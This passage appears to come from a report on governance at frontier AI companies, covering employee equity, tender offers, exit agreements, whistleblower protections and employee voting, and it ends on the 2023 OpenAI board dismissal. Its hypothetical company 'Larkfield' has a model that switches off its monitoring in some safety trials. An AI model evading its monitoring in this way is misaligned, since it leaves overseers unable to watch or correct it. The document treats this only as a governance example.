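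Shareholders who object to a risk they read about usually can't vote to remove it, but some of Anthropic's non-voting shares may eventually carry votes. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), partners' shares generally gain voting rights when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, so if Amazon sold its shares to such a buyer, the buyer could vote them even though Amazon can't.

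### Clauses for an investor who wants safety information

An investor who wants to know about a company's safety but not to run it needs terms that the standard package lacks. The wording below is a starting point for a lawyer.

| Subject | Sample wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Regular figures | With each quarter's accounts, the company will report how many safety tests it planned, completed and skipped, and how many trials failed | Counts are harder to blur than conclusions |
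| Major releases | Three working days before directors vote on a major release, the company will send the investor the number of trials and failures in every safety test | The investor can raise a concern while directors can still act |
| Incidents | The company will tell the investor about any safety incident on the day it reports the incident to a government | The company has already had to establish the facts |
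| Commitments | The company will send the old and new wording 14 days before it weakens a published safety commitment | Silent changes are easy to miss |
| Outside assessments | A technical expert acceptable to both sides may read assessors' full reports at the company's office and give the investor her conclusions | The investor learns the result without the trade secrets |
| Confidentiality | The investor will keep this information from anyone who trades the company's shares or builds competing models, but may give it to a regulator | The company can share more if it has less to fear |
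| No control | The investor may not approve, delay or change a release, and no payment will depend on what a report contains | Managers who lose money by finding faults will find fewer |
| Late reports | If a report is more than 30 days late, the independent directors will explain why in writing | Suing over a missing report is slow and expensive |
| Listing | When the company lists, it will publish the regular figures instead of sending them privately | Private rights usually end at that point |

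The investor should ask for these clauses before paying, because she will have little to bargain with afterwards. A founder might resist the clause on major releases, fearing that a nervous fund will leak the figures or pester directors. The founder could offer that clause only to investors who don't compete with the company, and limit each investor to one written question per release.

With that clause, Larkfield's fund would have learned on Monday that 9 of 200 trials had failed. The fund still couldn't have stopped Thursday's launch, but it could have sent the figures to the director before he voted.

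## Paying employees in shares and letting them sell

The engineer who ran the failed safety tests knows about them, whereas Larkfield's fund needs a special clause to find out. Much of her pay is in options that she can't turn into cash without the company's help. OpenAI's staff are in a similar position, as Anthropic's were until it listed in November 2026. The form of employees' pay, and the terms on which the company lets them sell shares, affect what they can say without risking money.

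### Options, stock units and profit units

A stock option normally lets an employee buy shares at their value on the day she received the option. *Stock Options of Adhesion* (Cable, 2025) describes standard terms under which she earns (or "vests") a quarter of her options after a year and the rest monthly over the next three years. A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a promise to give her a share once certain conditions are met. At a private company, she must usually have worked long enough and the company must have gone public or been sold. She pays nothing for the share, so an RSU keeps some value even if the share price falls.

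The difference affects how staff feel about risk. Suppose a launch is equally likely to raise Larkfield's value from $1 billion to $1.7 billion or to cut it to $200 million. The average is $950 million, so the launch is a bad bet for shareholders and for an employee with RSUs on 0.1% of the company, whose $1 million would become $950,000 on average. But the engineer's options on 0.1%, priced when Larkfield was worth $400 million, would bring her either $1.3 million or nothing. That averages $650,000, against $600,000 today, so on average she would gain from a launch that loses shareholders money.

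OpenAI used to pay staff partly in profit participation units, which were claims on the future profits of its for-profit arm. The company capped the returns of both employees and investors. Weiss doubts that such caps make people more careful about safety. Holders near their cap may also oppose spending money now on stricter standards whose benefits come later. After the restructuring of October 2025, employees held ordinary stock instead.

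Options and RSUs carry no votes until the employee receives actual shares, and OpenAI's profit units carried none. Cable gives this as one reason companies like options, since staff with votes could hold up major decisions. Even an employee who exercises her options may have signed away her voting rights.

Standard option terms also make resigning expensive. A departing employee usually has 90 days to exercise her vested options before she loses them. Larkfield's engineer would have to pay $400,000 to exercise hers, and perhaps tax on a $600,000 paper gain, without knowing when she could sell the shares. Employees with RSUs can leave, keep the units they have worked for, and wait. However, because of tax rules, companies generally set RSUs to expire after seven years if there has been no listing or sale. A researcher whose units expire next spring has a strong reason to want a listing by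 then, whatever she thinks of the company's safety.

### Why staff need permission to sell

Some employee stock plans forbid any sale that the company hasn't approved, and let it refuse for any reason. More often, the company has a right of first refusal, which lets it buy the shares on the terms the employee has agreed with an outsider. Few outsiders will spend weeks negotiating a purchase that the company can take from them, so in practice the employee needs the company to waive its right first. The employee also needs an exemption under securities law to resell unregistered shares.

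Founders, investors and staff traditionally waited for a listing or a sale of the company to sell their shares. As companies stayed private for longer, some began to organise share sales for their employees. Cable points out that standard option agreements don't promise these sales, so employees rely entirely on the company's goodwill to offer them. The sales also depend on demand from buyers. Trading through Carta, one of the firms that arrange them, fell from $7.4 billion in 2021 to $3.1 billion in 2022.

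### A tender offer step by step

Most of the large sales at AI companies have been tender offers, which generally work like this:

1. The company decides whether to hold a sale, and whether to buy the shares itself or bring in investors.
2. The company and the main buyer agree a price, often close to the one in the latest funding round. Employees can accept it or keep their shares.
3. The company decides who may sell. It may require a minimum period of service or ownership, limit each person to a dollar amount or a percentage of her holding, and exclude former employees or offer them worse terms.
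4. Holders receive the offer documents, which give the price, the deadline and the conditions, and the offer opens.
5. Each holder chooses how much to sell. If staff offer more than the buyers want, the company typically scales everyone back in proportion.
6. The offer closes, and the buyers pay.

A tender offer normally has to stay open for at least 20 business days. In April 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission cut this to 10 for some offers, partly, it said, to reduce the time in which market prices can move (SEC (2026)). Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Order Permits Shorter Tender Offer Timelines* (2026) explains that a private company's offer qualifies only if the company or a wholly owned subsidiary is the buyer and pays a fixed price in cash. If the company then changes the price or the number of shares, the offer has to stay open for five more business days, unless the company only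 increases the number slightly.

The law firm expects the order to encourage companies to run more of these sales themselves. That would suit companies that want to finish quickly, but staff would have only two weeks to take tax advice and decide on what may be the largest transaction of their lives.

The tender rules don't require a private company to give its staff anything like a prospectus, but the company must not mislead them about facts that matter to the price. A hidden safety fault could be such a fact if it threatened a major product, though the rules don't require the company to share its test results.

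### The main sales at OpenAI and Anthropic

The table's February 2024 figures come from *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, and the rest come from press reports, including those of CNBC, Reuters and Bloomberg. Neither company publishes full terms.

| Date | Company and buyer | Company value at the sale price | Amount | Who could sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | OpenAI, to venture funds | About $29 billion | About $300 million | Not published |
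| February 2024 | OpenAI, to Thrive Capital and others | $80 billion | Not published | Employees |
| Late 2024 | OpenAI, to SoftBank | $157 billion, or $210 a share | Up to $1.5 billion | Current and former staff who had held their units for two years, up to $10 million each |
| Spring 2025 | Anthropic, buying its own shares | $61.5 billion | Not published | Current and former staff with two years' service, up to a fifth of their equity and $2 million each |
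| October 2025 | OpenAI, to SoftBank, Thrive and others | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | Current and former staff who had held their shares for two years |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic (reported plan) | At least $350 billion | Not published | Not published |

The February 2024 sale was already under way when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman the previous November.

In June 2024, CNBC reported that in at least two of OpenAI's share sales, former employees could sell at most $2 million each, while current staff could sell up to $10 million. After complaints, OpenAI promised both groups the same limits and dates. The old rule made resigning expensive for long-serving staff, who had the largest holdings and often knew the most about the company.

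Anthropic's employees will depend less on share sales arranged by the company now that its shares trade on Nasdaq. Insiders at a newly listed company usually promise not to sell for some months, but after that they can sell without asking anyone. OpenAI's staff will need the company's cooperation to sell their shares until it lists too.

### What staff know about their shares

Private companies that pay staff in shares mostly do so under Rule 701, which exempts them from registering those shares with the regulator (eCFR, *Exemption for offers and sales of securities*). The company must give every recipient a copy of the stock plan. If it sells more than $10 million of securities this way in 12 months, it must also describe the risks of the investment and provide financial statements no more than 180 days old.

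The rule counts options at their exercise price, so the Larkfield engineer's options count as $400,000, and 26 grants of that size in a year would take the company over the threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic would have passed it long ago. Under the regulator's guidance since March 2026, a company that passes the threshold without making these disclosures loses the exemption for the whole 12-month offering.

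For options, the company can wait to disclose until shortly before the employee exercises them, which may be years after she took the job. Yifat Aran, a law professor, argues in *Making Disclosure Work for Start-Up Employees* (2019) that staff should learn at the time of the job offer what their shares might be worth. She would replace the financial statements with an independent valuation and an "exit waterfall", a calculation of who would get what if the company were sold at various prices.

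A waterfall can leave employees with much less than they expect. Suppose Larkfield's investors paid $300 million for 30% of the shares, on terms that let them take that money back first in a sale. If Larkfield sells for $400 million, the investors take $300 million and the other holders share $100 million. The engineer's 0.1% of the company would be worth about $143,000, not $400,000. Exercising her options would cost $400,000, so they would be worthless, even though the company sold for what it was worth when she received them.

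Many employees don't know even the basic figures. In a survey of Israeli startup staff that Cable cites, 66% didn't know what percentage of the company their options represented. *Equity illusions* (Aran and Murciano-Goroff, 2025) found that employees commonly respond to signals with no economic meaning, such as preferring a grant of more shares even when it gives them no larger a percentage of the company.

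In principle, an employee who owns shares in a Delaware company can ask to inspect its records. Delaware courts have long held that the company's charter and bylaws can't remove this right. But Alon-Beck (2021), in *Bargaining Inequality*, found that technology companies were increasingly using option agreements to make staff waive it until the company sold shares to the public. It was unclear whether Delaware's courts would enforce such a waiver. Delaware Lawyer (2022) stresses that employees need information to value their holdings. Shareholders also use inspections to investigate suspected wrongdoing, so a waiver takes away a right that might help an employee worried about safety.

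Cable is less worried. He compares employees to shoppers who never read the small print but still benefit because a few people do, and because companies care about their reputations. He takes the spread of RSUs and company-run share sales as a sign that competition for talent has improved pay even for employees who didn't ask for anything. He still thinks Aran's waterfalls deserve serious thought. His argument should apply strongly to AI researchers, who are in high demand. But competition improves only the terms that somebody notices, and OpenAI's staff overlooked an important one for years.

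### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the promise, could lose their vested profit units. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had left in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly. He refused to sign, though he expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

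Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said the clause should never have been in the documents and he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI broad power over vested units. It also reported that OpenAI had warned departing employees who hesitated to sign that they might be unable to take part in future sales, and had given some of them only a week to decide.

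Within days OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel vested units, whether or not they had signed. It released them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual, and removed the terms from its exit papers. In June it gave them equal access to share sales.

Altman's statement that OpenAI had never cancelled any units may well be true, but it's weak reassurance, because the company never has to carry out its threat if nearly everyone signs and stays quiet. The promise not to cancel units also wouldn't have been enough on its own, because an employee whom the company excluded from every sale couldn't turn her units into cash. Equal access to sales fixed that problem for former employees as a group, but OpenAI could change the policy again unless it is in their contracts.

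The episode partly supports Cable. Once the terms became public, OpenAI dropped them quickly to protect its reputation. But they had lasted for years because the people who knew about them had promised not to mention them.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

Reports of similar promises at Anthropic appeared in the summer of 2024. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, confirmed that some severance agreements had barred former employees from disparaging the company. He said that Anthropic had stopped using these terms, that anyone who had signed them was free to say so, and that the company regretted having been unclear about this. Some former employees objected that the agreements had been clear, since they explicitly required secrecy. Anthropic had reportedly refused at least one person's request to change the terms.

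The reports concern agreements that people signed in return for severance pay, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic threatened to cancel vested shares. The difference matters because an employee who turns down severance gives up extra money, while departing OpenAI employees stood to lose pay they had already earned. But secret promises of either kind make it harder to interpret a former employee's silence.

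### Pricing an objection

Suppose a researcher at a private AI company has $2 million of vested shares and $200,000 in savings. A month before the next tender offer, she considers publicly criticising a planned release. If the company excludes her from the sale, she keeps the shares but has to wait. She thinks this would make them worth 40% less to her, because the price may fall and the company may exclude her again. Her expected loss is then

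probability of exclusion × amount she could have sold × 40%.

The table varies the probability and the amount. The last row replaces the threat of exclusion with the harsher one in OpenAI's old documents, that she would lose the shares themselves.

| What she might lose | 5% chance | 20% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a sale of $400,000 (a fifth of her shares) | $8,000 | $32,000 | $80,000 |
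| Access to a sale of all $2 million | $40,000 | $160,000 | $400,000 |
| The $2 million of shares | $100,000 | $400,000 | $1 million |

The average loss understates the threat to someone who has nearly all her wealth in one company. Economists often assume that doubling a person's wealth is worth the same to her whether she starts rich or poor. On that assumption, the researcher would give up about $838,000, or 38% of her wealth, to avoid a 20% chance of losing her shares. That is more than twice the average loss of $400,000. If she had another $10 million in the bank from earlier sales, she would give up only about $429,000, or 3.5% of her wealth.

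Waiting to sell can also turn out well. OpenAI's valuation rose from $80 billion in February 2024 to $500 billion in October 2025, so someone it kept out of the 2024 sale but let into the 2025 one would have made far more money than by selling in 2024. But she couldn't have known that at the time, and she might have needed the cash sooner, for example to buy a house.

If the researcher still works at the company, her unvested shares may be a bigger worry. She would usually lose all of them if the company dismissed her, even without an exit agreement.

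An employee also has to guess how likely criticism is to get her excluded from a share sale, since companies seldom publish their grounds for excluding people. A company that doesn't intend to punish critics could easily remove most of this fear by stating in its stock plan that lawful criticism never affects who may sell. Somebody other than the chief executive, such as a committee of independent directors, could decide any exclusions and give reasons in writing.

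### Evidence from accounting fraud

*Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines whether stock options keep employees quiet. It covers several hundred American listed companies accused of misreporting their accounts between the mid-1990s and 2011. During the years of alleged misreporting, these companies gave ordinary employees more options than similar companies did, and more than they gave in other years. Among the accused companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face a whistleblower's allegation.

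This fits the idea that managers use options to buy silence. An employee who exposes inflated accounts lowers the share price and may make her own options worthless. But the researchers couldn't assign options at random. A company with inflated accounts looks successful, so it may hire more people and grant more options for reasons unrelated to whistleblowing. Its employees may also have less to complain about while the share price is rising. The sample also leaves out frauds that nobody alleged, where silence would have worked best.

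The finding is about accounting, where exposing misconduct nearly always hurts the share price. A safety warning may not hurt it, because a model that switches off its monitoring may still sell well. If customers don't care about the fault, employees who publicise it might lose little on their shares. On the other hand, an accountant can usually point to a rule that her company has broken, while an AI researcher is often warning about a danger that no law covers. The study makes it more plausible that equity discourages AI staff from speaking up, but it can't show by how much.

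### Whether cash frees people to object

*Amoral Drift* argues that equity gives employees an appetite for risk much like a shareholder's. People who live on a salary want a stable employer, but those with a stake in future profits prefer strategies that might make them rich. Unlike ordinary workers, AI researchers also have little reason to worry that a company chasing profit will cut their wages or jobs, because they can easily find work elsewhere.

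Many employees are already rich, and frequent share sales should arguably make them more independent. If a researcher has sold $1.5 million of her $2 million of shares, she would lose $25,000 from a safety delay that cut the share price by 5%, instead of $100,000. She could also resign without having to sell her house.

Whether share sales make employees less dependent on the company depends on how the company runs them. Once an employee has sold shares, the company can't take the money back. But if she expects another sale next year, on terms the company sets, she has a reason to keep management happy. In 2025, Anthropic let participants sell at most a fifth of their equity, so most of their wealth still depended on the company afterwards.

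Selling shares for cash also makes it easier for employees to leave. Aran's dissertation, *Securities regulation framework for employee equity-based compensation at privately held firms*, warns that valuable shares that staff can't sell may tie them too tightly to large private companies. Being able to sell helps a researcher who wants to resign in protest, but Hirschman argued that easy exit can also make people less likely to stay and push for change.

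Like Anthropic's founders, employees who pledge shares to charity may still care about the share price. Anthropic offered to match early employees' pledges of equity three to one, up to half of their holding. If an employee pledged $1 million of shares and the company matched it in shares, charities would expect $4 million, and a 5% fall in the price would cost the charities $200,000. An employee who cares a lot about those charities might find that loss harder to accept than one of her own.

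Nobody has compared how often AI staff object before and after they sell their shares, so the only evidence is individual cases. Kokotajlo spoke out when he expected it to cost him most of his wealth, so equity doesn't silence everyone. But his case was unusual enough to make the news, and most of the people who received the same papers apparently signed them.

*Amoral Drift* suggests tying equity to safety instead. Employees could receive more shares after three years if the company met its safety goals, and fewer if there were accidents. The chapter identifies two problems with this. Whoever measures safety would have great influence over pay, so the chapter proposes an outside referee similar to Anthropic's trust. Some dangers also take far longer than three years to appear. A third problem may be worse. If an accident cuts everyone's pay, an engineer who reports one costs her colleagues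 money. A company could avoid this by rewarding work that doesn't depend on good results, such as finishing planned tests on time or reporting faults early.

Paying more in cash would be simpler. The chapter assumes that startups have little to offer except equity, which was true of most AI companies when they were small. Anthropic now has enough cash to let safety staff take most of their pay in salary. They might earn less than colleagues who kept their shares, so the company would have to pay enough that good researchers still wanted the jobs.

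## Giving employees protection to speak and a vote

A researcher who takes most of her pay in cash has less to lose by objecting, but she still needs someone to hear her objection. The table lists five rights that a company or legislature can give employees, from weakest to strongest, and what each would have done for Larkfield's engineer in the week of the launch.

| Right | What employees get | At Larkfield |
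|---|---|---|
| Internal channel | A safe way to report a concern inside the company | She could have bypassed whoever wrote "testing complete" |
| Protected disclosure | Legal protection when they tell a regulator | She could have told the state, which probably couldn't have acted by Thursday |
| Consultation | A hearing and an answer before managers decide | The chief executive would have had to reply to her objection before the vote |
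| Vote on listed matters | Power to approve or block certain decisions | Nothing, unless the list included releases |
| Board seat | A director whom they elect | One of the five directors might well have known about the 9 bad trials |

Only a vote or a board seat gives employees any control. The other rights move facts to people who already have it.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, soon after OpenAI withdrew its exit agreements, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. They asked AI companies to promise four things:

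- to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and never to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay;
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

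Companies have the most reason to resist the last promise. Any employee who loses an argument can decide that the other routes have failed, and a company that expects leaks will share test results with fewer people. But if staff can never take concerns outside the company, managers can safely ignore the ones raised internally. As a compromise, the signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists.

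### Dangers that break no rule

The signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were unregulated. California's general statute, for example, protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of a law or regulation. No law forbids a model that switches off its monitoring in 4.5% of trials, so to be protected, the engineer would need to find a related violation, such as a false promise to customers.

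A stock market listing gives staff one more protection. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a listed company may not punish employees for telling a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress about conduct they reasonably believe defrauds shareholders. Staff at Anthropic and SpaceX now have this protection. A researcher could use it if her company warned investors that its models "may" evade oversight when she knew they already had. She would have to report that the company had deceived investors, even if her concern was the danger to the public.

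### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of the gap. It protects frontier developers' employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of SB 53 or, even if the company has broken no rule, a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

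The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a colleague covered by the law who can investigate or fix the problem. If the company punishes her and she sues, she has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her even without the report.

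Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and pass reports to officers and directors every quarter. If an employee files a report the day after one quarterly summary and the model launches a month later, the report could reach directors two months after the launch.

If Larkfield were in California and trained models large enough for the law to apply, its engineer would probably qualify, because she tests for safety. She would also need reasonable grounds to connect the monitoring fault with a disaster on the scale the law describes. These provisions would not protect a contractor, or a product engineer who read the same transcripts. Larkfield would not have to provide an anonymous channel, because its revenue of about $200 million is too low.

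The list of recipients leaves out journalists, outside assessors such as METR, and mission guardians such as Anthropic's trust. They are among those best placed to understand a warning or act on it quickly. A company can promise staff by contract the same protection when they report to its guardians and assessors.

### Federal and European rules

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect current and former employees and contractors across the United States, whether or not their job involved safety. The protection would cover reports of a violation of federal law, a security weakness, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, health or national security. An employer who retaliated could owe double back pay, and employees couldn't waive these rights. Neither chamber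 had voted on the bill by the end of 2025. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects former staff, contractors, job applicants and shareholders as well as current staff, but only when they report breaches of the EU laws it lists. The EU's AI Act extended that protection to people who report breaches of the act itself, with effect from August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office had already opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025.

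The focus on breaches matters less in Europe because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger can be a breach. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities haven't acted in time or the danger to the public is imminent. A researcher in San Francisco could use the reporting tool, but she probably couldn't rely on European employment law if her employer then fired her.

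### What the companies have published

OpenAI was the only leading developer to have published its full whistleblowing policy by mid-2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. Companies' public commitments still vary a lot in detail.

| Company | Where it makes the commitment | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Raising concerns policy (October 2024) | A hotline that takes anonymous reports, no retaliation, and freedom to contact government agencies |
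| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy (from October 2024) | Anonymous reports of breaches, a route to directors if the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, and no agreements that stop people raising safety concerns |
| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct | No retaliation for reporting breaches of law or company policy |
| Meta | Its general code of conduct | Much the same as Google's |
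| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Protection for telling government agencies about imminent threats to public safety |

Anthropic's approach lets staff report dangerous conduct that violates the company's policy even if it breaks no law. But the company can change that policy. In 2025, a researcher who believed Anthropic was training a model it had promised to pause could have reported a breach. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, and after that the same conduct might not have violated any rule.

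No policy can settle disputes in which a company dismisses someone who has complained and gives another reason. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, says he had sent directors a memo about weak security, and that OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI says it dismissed him for other reasons, not for his security concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53's rule on the burden of proof should help most in disputes like this, because the company would have to document its other reason convincingly.

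### Who exposes wrongdoing, and what it costs them

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced who first brought to light each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It credited employees with 17% of detections, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). Employees had little formal responsibility for finding fraud, but they had better access to the facts.

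In 82% of the cases with an identified employee whistleblower, that person lost or left the job, often under pressure, or had much reduced responsibilities afterwards. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government is often the victim and a whistleblower can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. They exposed 14% in industries where such rewards were generally unavailable. Health care differs in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

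SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. If it paid them 30% of the fines collected, the highest share the SEC pays, an AI researcher would receive at most $300,000 per violation, because each fine is capped at $1 million. That is less than the average loss of $400,000 faced by the researcher with a 20% chance of losing her shares, even before counting her salary. A reward large enough to change her decision would probably need funding from a source other than fines.

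Some evidence also supports internal channels. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports made inside more than 1,000 American companies. Companies whose staff used these systems more had fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them in the following years. Hotlines weren't assigned at random, so the pattern may simply reflect well-run companies encouraging more reports. Still, the result gives directors a reason to worry if nobody uses their company's channel.

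Both studies mostly concern misconduct that people can recognise by comparing it with a rule. A safety researcher's warning is often a forecast that may be wrong, and whoever receives it needs the expertise to judge it. This is why the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted the recipients to include an independent technical body, for which an ethics hotline run by lawyers would be a poor substitute.

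### A right to be consulted

Consultation means managers must tell staff about a planned decision early enough to change it, listen to objections, and answer them. European companies already have to consult employees' representatives about matters such as large redundancies. These rules protect workers' own interests and rarely cover dangers that a product poses to the public.

In one of the clearest cases of informal pressure changing an AI company's decision, around 4,000 Google employees signed a petition in 2018 against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. But employees had no right to be consulted about later changes, and Google removed the pledge on weapons in February 2025.

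Anthropic comes closer to formal consultation, because staff criticism of each Risk Report reaches the board and the trust. This doesn't let employees block anything, but it prevents executives from presenting a disputed judgement as unanimous. The arrangement takes little effort, and a company could extend it to any release that a member of the safety staff opposes in writing.

### Anthropic's Class E shares

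Anthropic's Class E shares go further by giving employees other than the co-founders a vote on a few limited matters. Under the company's filing, the class was to begin when the company completed its listing, which it announced on 20 November 2026.

Commentators describe those matters differently. *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Business Standard in September, relayed a report that employees would cast tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. After the filing, Popular AI wrote that Class E votes on specified protections. Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which suggests that some of the votes concern the trust's own powers.

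A tie-breaking vote counts only when the other voters are divided. If a change to the trust instead requires the consent of both founders and employees, each group has a veto. The employees' vote would then protect the trust against founders acting alone, but would also let founders overrule the trust if employees agree. Stokel-Walker calls changing Anthropic's structure "wickedly tricky" because several parties have to agree, which fits a consent requirement better than a tie-breaker.

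None of these accounts describes employees having a vote on whether to release a model. Employees don't elect a director through Class E either, since the trust and the general shareholder vote fill all seven seats in Zinner's breakdown.

Anyone judging Class E, or writing a similar class for another company, needs to check three terms in the charter.

How often employees vote depends on which matters require a vote. A proposal to abolish the trust comes up rarely, if ever, while a proposal to weaken a published safety commitment could come up several times a year. If only changes to the charter require a vote, managers can change anything in lesser documents without asking staff.

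The result of a vote can depend on how the threshold is defined. Suppose Larkfield has 400 employees, 240 of them vote on a change, and 132 are in favour. The change passes under the common rule that requires a majority of votes cast, because it has 55% of them. It falls well short if the rule requires a majority of all staff, because only 33% voted for it. The result can also depend on whether each person has one vote or senior staff have more.

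If employees who leave keep their voting shares, people working for competitors will eventually vote on the company's affairs. If they lose them, managers can change the result of a vote by choosing whom to dismiss. At Larkfield, if staff opposed a change by 210 to 190, dismissing 21 opponents would reverse the majority. Fast hiring can also change the result, since a company that doubles its staff in a year gives half the votes to people who have just arrived. A charter could limit the vote to people who have at least a year's service on the day managers announce the proposal, and let them vote even if they are dismissed after that day.

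### Employees on the board

The best evidence on employee directors comes from Germany, where companies have a supervisory board that appoints and oversees the management board. Employees generally elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with more than 500 employees and half in those with more than 2,000.

*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) uses a change in the law to estimate these directors' effects. Before August 1994, even small stock corporations had to give employees a third of the board seats. The reform exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but most older ones had to keep their employee seats. The paper compares stock corporations founded shortly before and after the cutoff, using companies the reform didn't affect to account for differences between older and younger businesses.

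Companies with employee directors had roughly 40 to 50% more fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, than companies without them, and they outsourced less. Many economists would have expected investment to fall, because owners might fear that employees would take the gains in higher wages. The researchers found no increase in the wages these companies paid relative to other companies, and no clear effect on profits.

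*Voice at Work*, by Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, studies a weaker right that employees of Finnish companies with at least 150 staff gained in 1991. They could demand representation on the board, in the management team or on an advisory council. The paper compares these companies with smaller ones before and after the change. The companies became slightly more productive and slightly more likely to survive. Employees were no less likely to resign, and their pay, health and job security improved at most a little. Interviews suggested that representatives mainly helped employees and managers exchange information and had little power to change decisions.

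These results should reassure an investor who fears that an employee director would ruin the company. They are much weaker evidence about safety, because neither study measured harm to customers or the public. The Finnish finding is relevant to Larkfield's problem, though, because staff there knew a fact that never reached the directors. One informed director out of five couldn't have stopped the launch alone, but she could have shown the transcripts to the other four.

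*Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013) tests the effect on safety more directly, by comparing unionised and non-unionised underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. After adjusting for differences such as size and location, Morantz found that unionised mines had 14 to 32% fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83% fewer deaths. Unions do much more than give workers a vote, and the mines may have differed in ways she couldn't observe. AI researchers also have a weaker personal reason than miners to insist on precautions, because they share most of the dangers with everyone else.

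### Whether staff would vote for their shares

Giving employees a vote could make a company less careful if they use it to protect their equity. Class E shares have no financial value, but their holders usually own other shares that do. OpenAI's staff supported Sam Altman in 2023, when a large share sale was pending.

A secret ballot weakens the financial pressure to vote against a delay. Suppose a researcher would lose $100,000 if staff voted for a delay, and 2,000 colleagues are each equally likely to vote either way. Her vote has about a 1.8% chance of deciding the result, so voting for delay costs her about $1,800 on average. If most colleagues clearly favour one side, the expected cost is almost zero. Her vote is equally unlikely to prevent the harm, so these odds don't make her more cautious, but she can follow her judgement at little expected cost. A public letter doesn't offer the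 same protection, because managers can see who signed and who didn't.

Employees have opposed profitable work before, but seldom when it would cost them much money. When Google employees petitioned against Project Maven, the contract was reportedly worth about $15 million at first, while Google's parent had revenue of more than $100 billion a year, so the petition hardly threatened the value of their shares. A vote on delaying a company's main model would be a much harder test of whether employees will oppose work they profit from, and no frontier company has held such a vote.

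Limiting the vote to safety staff would give it to people who understand the evidence and may care more about it. But managers choose who works on safety, and a team of 30 is easier to pressure than a workforce of 2,000.

A better answer is to give employees power only to protect safeguards, not to weaken them. Larkfield could let employees delay the weakening of a safety commitment until the independent directors had heard their reasons, but not let them approve a release or overrule a guardian. Staff who cared only about their shares would leave this power unused, and the company would be no less safe than before. If Mowshowitz is right about Anthropic, its employees can also help remove a safeguard, so their financial interests matter much more there.

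## Testing whether formal control holds: OpenAI in November 2023

On Thursday 16 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors signed a document dismissing Sam Altman as chief executive. They had the legal right to do this, and nobody outside the board had the right to reverse it. By the following Wednesday, Altman had his job back and three of the four were leaving the board.

No other guardians of a frontier AI company are known to have tried to remove their chief executive. The evidence about that week has improved since, because several of the people involved testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. (A jury rejected the suit in May 2026, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.)

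### Who held what on 16 November

OpenAI was then a nonprofit whose directors also controlled its for-profit company. Fried and Reiter quote the warning given to every investor in the company, which advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". The table draws on Fried and Reiter's account and on the October 2025 deposition of Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist in November 2023 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

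| Party | Stake | Information | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, outside directors | None | What executives told them, and a memo from Sutskever | Three of the six board votes |
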